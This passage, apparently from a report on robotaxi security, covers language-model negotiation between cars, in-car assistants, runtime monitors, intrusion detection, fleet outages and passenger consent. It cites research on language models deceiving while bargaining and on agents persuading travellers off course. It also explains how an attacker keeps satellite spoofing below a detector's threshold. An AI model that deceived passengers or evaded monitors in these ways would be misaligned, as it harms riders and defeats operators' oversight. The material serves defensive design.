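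The best compromise is probably to restrict what the software may do but let human operators use their judgment. The taxi stops for anyone in its way, because running someone over to end a standoff is unacceptable, but it does nothing else that the person demands. It keeps the doors locked unless the passenger opens them, and it leaves as soon as it has a clear path. I would let a trained human with a live view of the scene, rather than a rule or a language model, decide the harder question of whether the taxi should push past an attacker at the risk of injuring him.

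A robber can also threaten the passenger instead of the car and force them to change the destination. The passenger is entitled to make that change, so no check on the sender would reveal the threat. The passenger therefore needs a discreet way to signal for help.

### Cars that negotiate in words

In 2020, *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* described the idea of cars persuading one another by argument as still conceptual. Language models have since made it possible to try this, though so far only in simulation.

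*CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets simulated cars negotiate in ordinary language. Cars whose planned paths conflict form a group and take turns writing short messages. An evaluator scores their plan for consensus, safety and efficiency, and the cars revise it until they agree. Across 92 tasks with two to eight cars, the negotiating cars scored 88.53 out of 100 for driving, compared with 78.38 for cars that followed fixed traffic rules. The score combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions. The advantage came from merging and lane changes. At junctions, both methods completed 72% of tasks perfectly.

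All the cars in that experiment were honest. The design lets the evaluator run on any car in the group, so a dishonest car could end up summarising what everyone had agreed.

*SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence against dishonest messages. Four simulated cars shared descriptions of what they saw and intended to do, and an attacker altered some of the descriptions or invented extra cars to support the false ones. The defence checked for malicious content, compared each message with the receiving car's sensor readings, and compared the senders with one another.

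| Messages | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 55.94 | 72.07% | 0.51 |
| **None** | 34.72 | 55.71% | 1.04 |
| **False** | 30.31 | 42.63% | 0.55 |
| **False, with invented cars** | 35.13 | 49.32% | 0.72 |
| **False, with defence** | 51.27 | 62.53% | 0.49 |
| **False, with invented cars and defence** | 52.62 | 65.27% | 0.65 |

Cars that received false messages scored worse than cars that received none, except when the attacker also invented cars, in which case the scores were about the same. In both cases, the cars that received false messages had fewer collisions, and the main damage was that they completed less of their routes. For a taxi operator, this suggests that false messages might be more likely to strand a vehicle than to make it crash. The defence recovered most of the loss, but it took between 0.7 and 3.1 seconds depending on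 the model, while Gao and colleagues put the real-time requirement at 20 to 500 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a taxi travels about 10 metres in 0.7 seconds and 43 metres in 3.1 seconds. The invented cars only roughly approximate collusion, since the experiment included no side payments.

The instructions given to a negotiating model can matter more than the traffic. In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of a language model divide road space between driverless and human-driven cars. Each copy set a private target and announced a public claim, and they had a deal if the claims added up to no more than the whole road. When both were told to be aggressive, they agreed within five rounds in 31.85% of trials. When both were told to be fair, they agreed in 99.26%, but in more than a quarter of the trials they didn't reach an agreement that used enough of the road. The models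 represented whole populations of vehicles, so the figures don't predict how two cars would bargain at a merge.

Training a model to earn money adds another risk. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception by language models bargaining in simulation, and warns about agents trained to maximise financial gain. A taxi company that rewarded its negotiating software only for revenue might get a model that misleads other road users or its own passengers.

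*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the diverted taxi. In a simplified New York, 150 agents tried to reach their destinations while 100 others, posing as helpful strangers, tried to talk them into passing advertising billboards. After repeated training to resist, 70.7% of the travellers still passed a billboard in the best round, but they immediately followed a bad suggestion less than 10% of the time, so most of the exposure came later or indirectly.

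The 70.7% figure probably overstates how well persuasion works, because it includes travellers who would have passed a billboard anyway. The model was also small, with 4 billion parameters. Still, the gap between the two figures is a reason to compare the taxi's whole route with the booking, since checking each reply separately could miss a gradual diversion.

### What in-car assistants can change

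Passengers in some robotaxis can already talk to a language model, but it has little control over the journey. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) says riders in its new Ojai vehicles can use Google's Gemini assistant to change the temperature, ask about the trip or request a pullover. According to Waymo, the assistant controls no other movement or routing and has no access to real-time driving data. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) says the assistant operates "entirely independently" of the driving system, which is slightly too strong if a voice request can lead to a stop.

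An earlier, unreleased version of Waymo's assistant shows how such a limit works. Jane Manchun Wong found its instructions in the code of Waymo's app, along with a list of the functions it could call. These covered cabin lights, music, temperature, the car's current location and a call to rider support. None could change the route, so even a passenger who persuaded the model to change it would have failed. The Decoder's *Waymo's leaked system prompt reveals a 1,200-line rulebook* also reports a clear separation between the assistant and the driving system.

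That list also had no pullover function, but the released assistant can request a pullover, so an operator should check the list of functions after every update. If the diverted taxi had the assistant Waymo describes, a conversation with it could account for the stop but not for the taxi leaving its route.

Assistants in privately owned cars vary more. Google says Gemini can control Google apps and services in cars with Google's built-in software, that its functions differ by manufacturer, and that nobody should rely on it for safety-related matters.

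### A written mandate and a replay test

An operator that allows negotiation should start with a written list of what is negotiable. The entries below are for an imaginary taxi company.

| Item | Taxi empty | Passenger aboard |
|---|---|---|
| **Place in a queue or at a merge** | Yes | Yes, up to two minutes' delay per trip |
| **Paying for priority** | Up to 20 cents | Only from a budget the passenger has set |
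| **Accepting money to wait** | Yes | Only if the passenger agrees and receives the money |
| **Charging slot** | Yes | No |
| **Drop-off point** | Not applicable | Only if the passenger confirms the change |
| **Doors and passenger data** | No | No |
| **Speed limits, safe gaps and pedestrians' right of way** | No | No |

The two-minute limit applies to the whole trip because small concessions add up. A taxi that gives way 20 times for 15 seconds each time delays its passenger by five minutes, even though each deal looks reasonable on its own.

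Ordinary code outside the language model should enforce these limits, since a persuasive message may lead the model to disregard a limit written in its instructions. The model can fill in a form that names the other party, the item, the price and the delay. A small separate program then checks the form against the list and the running totals, and signs a binding agreement only if the form is within the limits. Only that program holds the signing key, so even if a rival's software manipulates the model, it can get no more than the list allows. The program is also simple enough to verify formally.

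Offers from outside need signatures too, so that the log records who made them. The log should also include refused offers and the model's version. If the model sets a private target, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the log should include that target and the public claim. All payments should go through one company account, so that an auditor can compare them with the logged deals.

Two fleet owners can still arrange a side payment in person, and the taxi's log will have no record of it. An auditor might notice it in the pattern of bids. If a company's vans bid 0 in 90% of auctions against this fleet but in only 10% of auctions against others, the auditor should investigate the difference.

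When a decision looks suspicious, investigators can replay it with and without the offer. For the diverted taxi, they would run the decision 20 times with the shopping centre's offer and 20 times without it. If the taxi chose the detour 18 times with the offer and once without it, the offer very likely caused the detour. The investigators would then check whether the list allowed the taxi to accept the offer.

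Removing one offer at a time can mislead investigators. If two shops in the same centre had each offered enough to attract the taxi, it would still go there with either offer removed, so neither offer would seem to have influenced it. Investigators should first remove all the offers and then put them back one by one. In a negotiation with several rounds, they also have to remove every later message that refers to a removed offer. This makes the replay less certain because nobody knows what the other party would have written instead.

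## Monitoring the vehicle in service and responding to an alarm

The operator can replay a recorded decision to explain the taxi's detour afterwards. While the taxi is on the road, the operator depends on software that monitors its driving and on staff who know how to respond to an alarm.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

An independent safety layer is a small, provable checker that can overrule a large driving model. The standard design for one is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee, a simple safe controller for dangerous situations, and a runtime monitor that selects between them. Engineers originally used the architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. The standard ASTM F3269 describes much the same structure for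 aircraft, with a recovery function in place of the safe controller.

In a taxi, the following cycle might repeat ten times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a steering angle and an acceleration.
2. The monitor calculates where the taxi would be one cycle later.
3. It checks whether the safe controller could still avoid a collision from there.
4. If so, the proposal goes to the steering and brakes. If not, the safe controller takes over and brakes.

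The monitor has to check one cycle ahead because a later handover might leave the safe controller too little room to stop. Some monitors can also modify a proposal, for example by reducing the acceleration, which passengers would notice less than sudden braking.

The safe controller can be small because it doesn't have to do the learned controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. A taxi's safe controller doesn't need to find an address, only to slow down, stay in its lane and stop.

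*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that resting the safety argument entirely on the monitor appeals to developers because they can then retrain or replace the learned controller without repeating the argument. The paper also warns that a widely used way of certifying monitors violates the conditions for this. The separation between monitor and controller could fail if, for example, the monitor gets its list of nearby cars from the learned perception stage and engineers validated the monitor using the old network's error rates. A retrained network may miss different cars, so the old validation would no longer apply.

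### A following distance the monitor can check

The monitor needs rules that it can calculate quickly. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the company Mobileye published a set of them in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule gives the smallest gap at which a car can avoid hitting the car in front, even if that car suddenly brakes as hard as it can:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

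Here *v* is the taxi's speed and *u* the speed of the car in front. The taxi needs *ρ* seconds to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at *a* during that time. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the car in front brakes at up to *B*.

Suppose the taxi and the car in front are both travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The taxi's response time is 0.5 seconds, during which it could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. The taxi then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and the car in front brakes at 8. If the taxi accelerates throughout the response time, it covers 10 + 0.4 metres and reaches 21.5 metres per second. It needs another 21.5²/8 ≈ 57.8 metres to stop, while the car in front stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The required gap is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres, or a little over two seconds at 20 metres per second.

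The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Required gap |
|---|---|
| **None** | 43 m |
| **Response time of 1 s instead of 0.5 s** | 63 m |
| **Taxi brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4** | 24 m |
| **Car in front brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 8** | 35 m |

An operator who wants shorter gaps could assume that the taxi always brakes at 6, but the guarantee would then fail on a wet road that allows only 4.

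This rule would not have stopped the diverted taxi. A taxi sent to a forged destination can keep its 43 metres all the way there, so the monitor will approve every step. Detecting the diversion requires a separate rule, such as the 50-metre limit around the booked route, but an order sent with a stolen login would get past that too.

The monitor also fails if it shares sensors with the learned controller and those sensors receive a false signal. Suppose the signal makes both programs measure a 30-metre gap as 45 metres, which they classify as long enough. If the car in front then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the taxi hits it at about 10 metres per second, or 37 km/h, under the same assumptions as before.

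Adding a second copy of the monitor wouldn't help, because it would make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that conventional redundancy is still vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, which are common in learned components, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces the overlap in faults. The nuclear industry has a similar problem. *GURU* (2026) cites operating experience in which the main concern about several systems failing together was software faults shared by every identical copy, and describes design diversity as the established defence.

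A taxi's monitor could measure the gap with its own radar while the learned controller relies mainly on cameras and lidar. The monitor should also have its own power supply and its own connection to the brakes. A radar-only monitor may brake for harmless metal objects such as sign gantries. Needless braking on a fast road can cause a collision, so the operator has to measure how often the monitor brakes needlessly.

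### Watching the network and the motion

Rules about distance deal with known dangers. Anomaly detection, which compares the vehicle with its normal behaviour, can also catch attacks that nobody anticipated.

On the vehicle's internal network, many messages arrive at fixed intervals. If the brake unit reports every 10 milliseconds and an intruder adds forged reports at the same rate, the number of messages doubles, which is easy to detect. A more careful intruder silences the genuine unit first and sends forged reports on its schedule. *Fingerprinting Electronic Control Units for Vehicle Intrusion Detection* (Kyong-Tak Cho and Kang Shin, 2016) describes a detector for this case, which recognises each unit by the tiny error in its clock and had a reported false-alarm rate of 0.055%.

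A brake unit running altered firmware would still send messages on time and with the right clock. Dafoe and colleagues point out that intrusion detection may miss malicious firmware that causes no unusual network traffic. They add that if every alarm triggered an automatic repair, even a low false-alarm rate would cause frequent repairs.

Motion is harder to fake because the readings have to be physically consistent with one another. When a car corners without sliding, its sideways acceleration is roughly its speed multiplied by its rate of turn. At 10 metres per second and 0.2 radians per second, that gives 2 metres per second squared. If the accelerometer reads 0.5, at least one of the three readings is wrong.

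Chen uses a dozen such relations, including ones between the pedals, speed and acceleration, and between engine speed, gear and road speed. Since each reading appears in several relations, the pattern of failures helps identify the false one. A wrong road speed would break both the cornering relation and the engine relation, while a wrong sideways acceleration would break the cornering relation but not the engine relation. Sliding tyres also break some relations, so a detector that doesn't account for sliding will raise false alarms on icy roads.

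Chen tested one of the detectors on acceleration readings that were wrong by 0.05 to 0.09 g, because even errors that small quickly add up in an inertial position estimate.

An attacker who knows the detector can stay below its threshold. Suppose a monitor compares the taxi's satellite position with the position calculated from its wheel rotation. Worn tyres can make the measured distance wrong by 1.5%, so at 20 metres per second the two positions can drift apart by 0.3 metres every second without an attack. The monitor therefore ignores the first 0.3 metres of drift each second, adds up the rest, and raises an alarm when the total passes 5 metres.

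| False satellite signal | What the monitor does | Error in position |
|---|---|---|
| **Jumps by 10 m** | Alarm at once | 10 m |
| **Drifts by 0.5 m per second** | Alarm after 26 seconds | 13 m |
| **Drifts by 0.25 m per second** | No alarm | 15 m after a minute, and still growing |

Lowering the allowance to 0.2 would catch the slow drift but also raise an alarm for every taxi with worn tyres. Matching the surroundings to a stored map is a better remedy, because the attacker can then build up an error only between one landmark and the next.

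These detectors would still miss a diversion if the vehicle drove smoothly and its sensors were accurate. Comparing the route with the booking would reveal the diversion immediately, but roadworks and police closures also cause legitimate detours every day.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one taxi trip in a million involves a compromised vehicle, and a detector raises an alarm on 99% of compromised trips and 0.1% of the others. In a million trips, it raises an average of 0.99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

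A second, independent check with the same error rates changes this dramatically if the operator acts only when both raise an alarm:

| Condition for acting | Real cases caught per million trips | False alarms per million trips | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One check** | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| **Two independent checks agree** | 0.98 | 1 | About half |
| **Three independent checks agree** | 0.97 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
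| **Two checks agree, but a tenth of false alarms affect both** | 0.98 | 101 | 1% |

The last row is probably closer to reality than the second. A closed road can make a taxi both leave its route and stop unexpectedly, so a route monitor and a stop monitor will often raise false alarms together. Attestation is much less likely to raise a false alarm at the same time, since a closed road doesn't change a digest. But attestation doesn't detect forged commands, so an operator who always waited for it to fail before responding would miss them.

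The second check therefore has to suit the suspected cause. If the operator suspects a forged command, they can compare the orders the taxi received with the orders the server sent. An order that appears only in the taxi's log is strong evidence of forgery. If the attacker used a dispatcher's stolen login, the logs will match, and somebody has to phone the dispatcher to ask whether they sent the order.

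GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* reports that Waymo provides about 500,000 paid trips a week. At that volume, the single check above would raise about 500 false alarms a week and detect one compromised taxi every two weeks. Staff would have to dismiss about 1,000 false alarms for each real one, and would probably dismiss the real one too.

The false-alarm rate in this example applies to a whole trip, but detectors often make a decision at least once a second. At one decision a second, a detector makes 1,200 decisions in a 20-minute trip. If Cho and Shin's 0.055% false-alarm rate applied to each decision, and the errors were independent, about half of all trips would have at least one false alarm. To keep the rate at 0.1% per trip, the detector could raise only one false alarm in 1.2 million decisions. An operator should ask a supplier for the number of false alarms per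 trip or per thousand hours of driving.

Nobody knows the true share of compromised trips, and it can change suddenly. If an attack is spreading through the fleet and 100 trips in a million are compromised, the same single check gives about 1,100 alarms, of which 99 are real. Once the operator confirms one compromise, it should take the next alarm much more seriously, especially if it comes from a taxi with the same software.

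### From the alarm to the return to service

Because most first alarms are false, the response starts with steps that do little harm if nothing is wrong. For the diverted taxi, it might go as follows:

1. **Confirm.** Staff compare the order logs, request a fresh attestation quote, and phone the passenger. They use channels that the attacker probably doesn't control and set a deadline, perhaps 30 seconds. Without a deadline, an attacker could gain time simply by jamming the connection.
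2. **Reach a minimal risk condition.** The taxi stops somewhere safe, such as a parking bay. The safe controller should carry out the stop, because the main driving computer may be the one under the attacker's control.
3. **Isolate.** Staff close the taxi's channels for updates, new routes and negotiation. They leave the emergency call and position reports open, and they keep the computers switched on because turning them off erases the working memory.
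4. **Revoke keys.** The operator withdraws the taxi's certificates and any login or signing key that the attacker may have used.
5. **Preserve records.** Investigators copy the memory, the sensor recordings and the logs from both the taxi and the servers. They record a digest of each copy and store it elsewhere, so that they can later show that nobody changed it.
6. **Restore.** The workshop installs approved software that fixes the flaw, and issues new keys.
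7. **Return to service.** The taxi passes attestation and a test drive without passengers. Someone who didn't do the repair then approves its return.

If the operator revokes its server's signing key before the taxi has stopped, the taxi will reject a genuine command to stop. But if the attacker is using that key to steer other taxis, waiting is worse. The operator should therefore keep a separate key that can only command a safe stop, so that it can revoke the ordinary key immediately and still stop the taxi.

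Evidence has to be recorded before the software is restored, because reinstalling the software may destroy it. Automatic repair, as in DACER, conflicts with this because the control unit rolls back its firmware within seconds. The storage should keep a copy of the altered firmware for the investigators.

If the taxi is driving dangerously, for example into oncoming traffic, the first two steps are reversed, and the taxi has to stop before anyone checks a log.

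### Stopping or continuing

A car can usually stop within seconds, and other vehicles often can't:

| | Distance to stop | Danger in stopping | Usual fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Car** | About 24 m from 50 km/h at 4 m/s² | Rear-end collision, passenger stranded among moving traffic | Drive slowly to a safe place, then stop |
| **Train** | About 1.2 km from 160 km/h at 0.8 m/s² | Fire or evacuation in a tunnel or on a bridge | Stop, but leave the tunnel first if possible |
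| **Ship** | Up to several kilometres for a large ship | Drifting onto rocks or into another ship's path | Slow down in open water, hold position or anchor |
| **Aircraft** | Cannot stop in the air, except for drones that hover | Loss of lift | Continue under a trusted controller and land |

Stopping is normally the safe choice for a train because signals keep other trains away. The main exception is a fire in a tunnel, and on many lines the driver can override the passengers' emergency brake until the train is out of the tunnel. If a ship's navigation can no longer be trusted near the coast, running slowly under manual control may be safer than turning the engine off.

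An aircraft needs the most capable fallback because its safe controller has to fly, navigate and land. This makes the controller much harder to keep simple than a taxi's. A small drone can hover, but only until its battery runs low, and then it needs a landing site. If deceptive signs can influence the choice of site, the drone should return to one its operator stored before take-off.

The consequences of a false alarm also differ between vehicles. A taxi that pulls into a parking bay for two minutes causes little disruption, while an airliner that diverts to another airport inconveniences hundreds of people and takes some risk with an unplanned landing. Aircraft operators can therefore justify checking an alarm more thoroughly before they act, and they usually have more time to do so.

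### When a whole fleet stops

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and counted more than 100 stopped taxis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their taxi had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with cars passing on both sides. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports that some passengers spent nearly two hours inside. Carscoops (2026) puts the number of taxis at around 200 and reports several collisions but no injuries.

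News reports give two more specific accounts of the cause. Carscoops cites an unnamed source who said Baidu's engineers had ordered the taxis to stop and collect data. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, which relays Nikkei Asia and Reuters, describes this as a preliminary finding and says the engineers acted without permission. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) instead says the taxis lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal risk strategy. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported on 5 September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause.

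The two accounts call for different remedies. If engineers sent the order without permission, requiring a second approver might have prevented this insider misuse of a command channel. If the connection failed, every taxi may have followed its safety design, but that design was wrong for a ring road. In both cases, stopping was supposed to be safe for each taxi but created a hazard for the city.

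The consequences lasted for months. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports that regulators stopped issuing new licences and that Baidu's Wuhan service was suspended. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China allowed robotaxi permits again in July. FintecDaily says users could book Apollo Go taxis in some of Wuhan's outer districts from August. Starting again on quieter roads is sensible, but without a published cause, outsiders can't judge whether Baidu fixed the problem before restarting.

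San Francisco had a similar problem on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a "concentrated spike" in requests delayed the answers, Waymo explained in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

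Such a backlog can grow quickly. For example, if 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 140 requests a minute. If 200 a minute arrive for half an hour, 1,800 will be waiting at the end, and a new request will wait about 13 minutes. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

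SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, says that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. At least 63 times, someone had to retrieve a car manually. The authority also mentions "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, Waymo's whole Bay Area fleet is just over 800. The larger figure is probably a count of stops rather than cars, since GSMinfo reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more.

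Stopped taxis can also block one another. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco did, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) makes the general point that when every vehicle has its own safety monitor, engineers still have to examine how the separately controlled vehicles interact.

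Even a stationary taxi doesn't stay stable forever. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that about a dozen Waymo cars were stuck in gridlock after the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. Some were stuck until their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to remove some of the cars.

None of these events has been shown to be an attack, but an attacker could aim for the same result. He might be able to stop many taxis without taking over any of them, by jamming the mobile network, cutting power to traffic lights or flooding the assistance desk with requests. Two stopped taxis can block a two-lane street outside a fire station. An overly sensitive alarm system makes this easier, because an attacker who can set off alarms can stop the fleet without defeating any other protection.

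Taxis therefore need to cope with a lost connection on their own. A draft Chinese standard described by 凤凰网 would require the driving system to handle the situation locally if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. A taxi could use its stored map to drive slowly to the nearest legal parking place, and stop in a traffic lane only if it can't trust its sensors or controls.

An operator that finds a compromise in one taxi has to decide what to do with the others, which probably share the flaw. It can respond in stages:

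- It stops accepting new bookings, which creates no hazard on the road.
- It ends current trips at the nearest safe place and sends the empty taxis to depots.
- It orders an immediate stop only for taxis that show signs of dangerous control.

An order for the whole fleet to pull over should need two people, unlike an order for a single taxi. The server should send the fleet order in small batches, starting with empty taxis on quiet streets, and pause automatically if the first taxis stop in traffic lanes.

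## What passengers can consent to and how they are told

When Baidu's taxis stopped in the middle lane of a ring road in Wuhan, the passengers had to decide whether to get out, without knowing why the cars had stopped. The passenger in the diverted taxi has the same problem. The operator has to know what she agreed to when she booked the trip, and what to tell her when the taxi does something she didn't agree to.

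### What a tap on "accept" covers

Pattinson, Chen and Basu, in *Legal issues in automated vehicles*, define consent as a voluntary agreement by someone who is aware of its potential consequences, including the risks. They wrote about drivers who share control with a partly automated car, but the definition also suits passengers. To consent, a passenger must have the relevant information, understand it and be free to refuse. Research ethics also requires that people be able to withdraw after agreeing.

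Accepting the terms in an app rarely meets all of these conditions, and what is missing depends on what the passenger is accepting:

| | What the passenger needs to know | Freedom to refuse or withdraw | Where accepting the terms falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk of the ride** | How the crash record compares with other ways to travel | Can travel another way; can withdraw only once the car has stopped somewhere safe | A general warning gives no idea of the size of the risk |
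| **Recording** | What cameras and microphones capture, who sees it and how long they keep it | Can refuse cabin recording if the operator makes it optional; can't take back footage already shared | A friend who shares the ride never accepted the terms |
| **Remote assistance** | What staff can see and change | Can refuse only by not riding | The passenger may not notice when a session starts |
| **Changed route** | The reason, the new route and the delay | Can refuse a detour that earns the operator money, but not one around a closed road | A clause that routes may vary doesn't separate the two |
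| **Stop or delivery by an authority** | Who gave the order and on what grounds | None, if the order is lawful | The terms can warn the passenger, but her agreement isn't what makes the order lawful |

An operator could give passengers numbers for the risk of a crash. At the average death rate on American roads, a five-mile trip carries about a 1 in 18 million chance of a death, and the operator could give its own record for comparison. It can't do the same for hacking, so it can honestly tell passengers only that the risk exists and that its size is unknown.

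Information given at booking also does little to help a passenger who becomes confused during the trip. *Defining, measuring, and modeling passenger's in-vehicle experience and acceptance of automated vehicles* (2023) suggests that passengers may perceive more risk than drivers do, because they may not understand what the vehicle is about to do and cannot intervene.

Silence is weak evidence of agreement. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019) discusses a taxi passenger who says nothing while the driver takes a route that brings back a past trauma. Her consent is reluctant at best, though it may be enough in law. An attentive driver might notice that she has closed her eyes or turned away from the window, but a driverless taxi probably wouldn't. The operator therefore shouldn't treat an unanswered message about a new route as consent. The taxi should keep to the booked route until the passenger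 replies, unless a road on it is closed.

### Passengers, bystanders and public permission

Some ethicists hold that consent is necessary. Their best argument is that a passenger entrusts her body to a machine she can't control, so nobody else should decide how much danger she accepts. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that the risk driving software imposes on a road user should reflect vulnerability, voluntariness and consent. A taxi designed this way might put slightly more risk on its passenger, who chose the ride, than on a cyclist who didn't. Critics can reply that people use lifts and trains every day without informed consent and rely on inspectors instead. The ride may also not be very voluntary if a driverless taxi is the only way home at 2 a.m.

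Others think riders' consent is insufficient because it leaves out everyone outside the car. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) points out that riders can consent before they enter a test vehicle, but no company could ask every person the vehicle might meet and injure. One reply is that nobody asks pedestrians to consent to human drivers either. This reply is stronger for an established service than for a test, since one purpose of a test is to find out how dangerous the car is.

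*Mutual Benefit* compares road tests with research in emergency medicine, where doctors often can't ask the patient. American rules neither forbid such research nor assume that everyone agrees to it. For road tests, the paper proposes that companies share their data with the public as an imperfect proxy for consent, because a community can't give informed consent to something it knows little about.

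A third position replaces individual consent with public authorisation. Connected Automated Driving's *How to deliver safe, ethical, equitable road use with automated vehicles* describes a project in which developers and regulators ask communities how automated vehicles should behave, and regulators then oversee a framework based on the answers. This approach includes people the vehicles might hit, and a regulator can enforce the result. However, a majority may accept risks that fall mainly on a few people, such as those who cross the road slowly. Public authorisation also doesn't establish whether a particular passenger agreed to a microphone in the cabin or a stop at a shopping centre on a given trip.

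The most workable arrangement is probably for public bodies to decide which risks robotaxis may impose on people in the street, and for operators to ask passengers about matters that mainly affect them, such as cabin recording, commercial detours and the drop-off point. *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* proposes an "ethics assurance case", a structured record of how designers turned ethical principles into design decisions. An operator could use one to document who accepted each risk and on whose behalf.

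### When someone else takes over

Suppose an intruder tests a dispatcher's stolen login by taking over the taxi, and the taxi brings the passenger to the right address without breaking any traffic rules. She still didn't consent to that ride, because she agreed to a service run by a named operator and the people who act for it, and the intruder is not one of them.

Medical law offers a parallel. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a patient who consents to an operation by one surgeon can sue for battery if another performs it without his consent, even if he suffers no physical injury. A taxi operator can't avoid the problem by writing broader terms, because "We may change your route" gives permission to the operator, not to an intruder.

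Many surprises stay within the agreement. A second remote assistant may take over from the first, or the taxi may pull over because a camera has failed, which is an ordinary risk of the ride. A deceptive sign that redirects the taxi is a less obvious case. The named parties still run the taxi, but someone else chose where it would go, so that part of the ride also falls outside the agreement.

A hidden takeover also prevents the passenger from withdrawing her consent, since she can't object to something she doesn't know about. That is the best reason to tell her about a suspected compromise even while the taxi is driving well.

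### Police orders with a passenger aboard

The police don't need a passenger's consent to stop a taxi, but they need a legal basis. The US Supreme Court held in *Brendlin v. California* (2007) that a traffic stop seizes the passenger as well as the driver, so a passenger can challenge an unlawful stop in court.

Taking her somewhere is a bigger step. In *Hayes v. Florida* (1985), the same court held that police need probable cause or a warrant to forcibly remove a person from a place where he is entitled to be and take him to a police station for investigation. With a driverless taxi, police might get the same result by sending a message to a company, and how courts would apply the rule to that is an open question. California's emergency orders raise this problem less because they clear an area without setting anyone's destination.

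Waymo told riders in a May 2024 version of its help pages that its cars pull over for police lights and sirens. Support staff then contact the rider through the car's speakers or by phone, and also speak to the officers. According to an older account in the Sun Journal, a stopped car can unlock its doors and lower its windows. The News Wheel's *Will All Self-Driving Cars React to Police This Way?* says officers could also phone the company using the number on the car and have the car pull over. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) still includes a toll-free hotline for first responders.

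All these procedures either stop the car or start a conversation. Tesla's remote staff can change the destination and unlock the doors, so an officer who persuaded them could have the passenger taken somewhere else. Waymo and Zoox say their remote assistants can only suggest a path, but any operator's dispatch server could presumably send a new destination.

An impostor could exploit both the lights and the hotline. Anyone can buy flashing lights, and anyone can claim to be an officer on the phone. When Waymo introduced its plan for the police, Government Technology reported that callers would identify a car by its number plate and location, which any bystander can see. Operators could deal with the different kinds of order as follows:

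- **Stop.** The taxi obeys at once, since a needless stop usually does little harm. The doors stay locked until staff have confirmed with the police control room that the officers are real, unless the passenger opens them or there is an emergency.
- **Leave the area.** The taxi obeys and tells the passenger why. It then takes another road to her destination or lets her out.
- **Go to a particular place.** Staff ring the control room on a number they already have, and a manager checks the legal basis before anyone changes the destination. A passenger who has collapsed and needs a hospital is the obvious exception.

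For the diverted taxi, a record of that call would show whether a real officer gave the order, but not whether the order was lawful.

### Checking the car, stopping it and getting out

California's Public Utilities Commission requires robotaxi companies to have a Passenger Safety Plan, which covers topics such as how riders identify their car and contact staff. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) requests approval of an updated plan in connection with an expansion of the conditions in which its cars operate.

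A PIN typed into the car lets the company check that it has the right passenger, but a fake taxi could accept any number, so the passenger needs a way to check the car first. The operator's server can send the same random word to her phone and to the booked taxi, which displays the word when her phone is within a few metres. An attacker who copied the number plate wouldn't know the word. This check wouldn't have exposed the diversion, because she had got into the right car.

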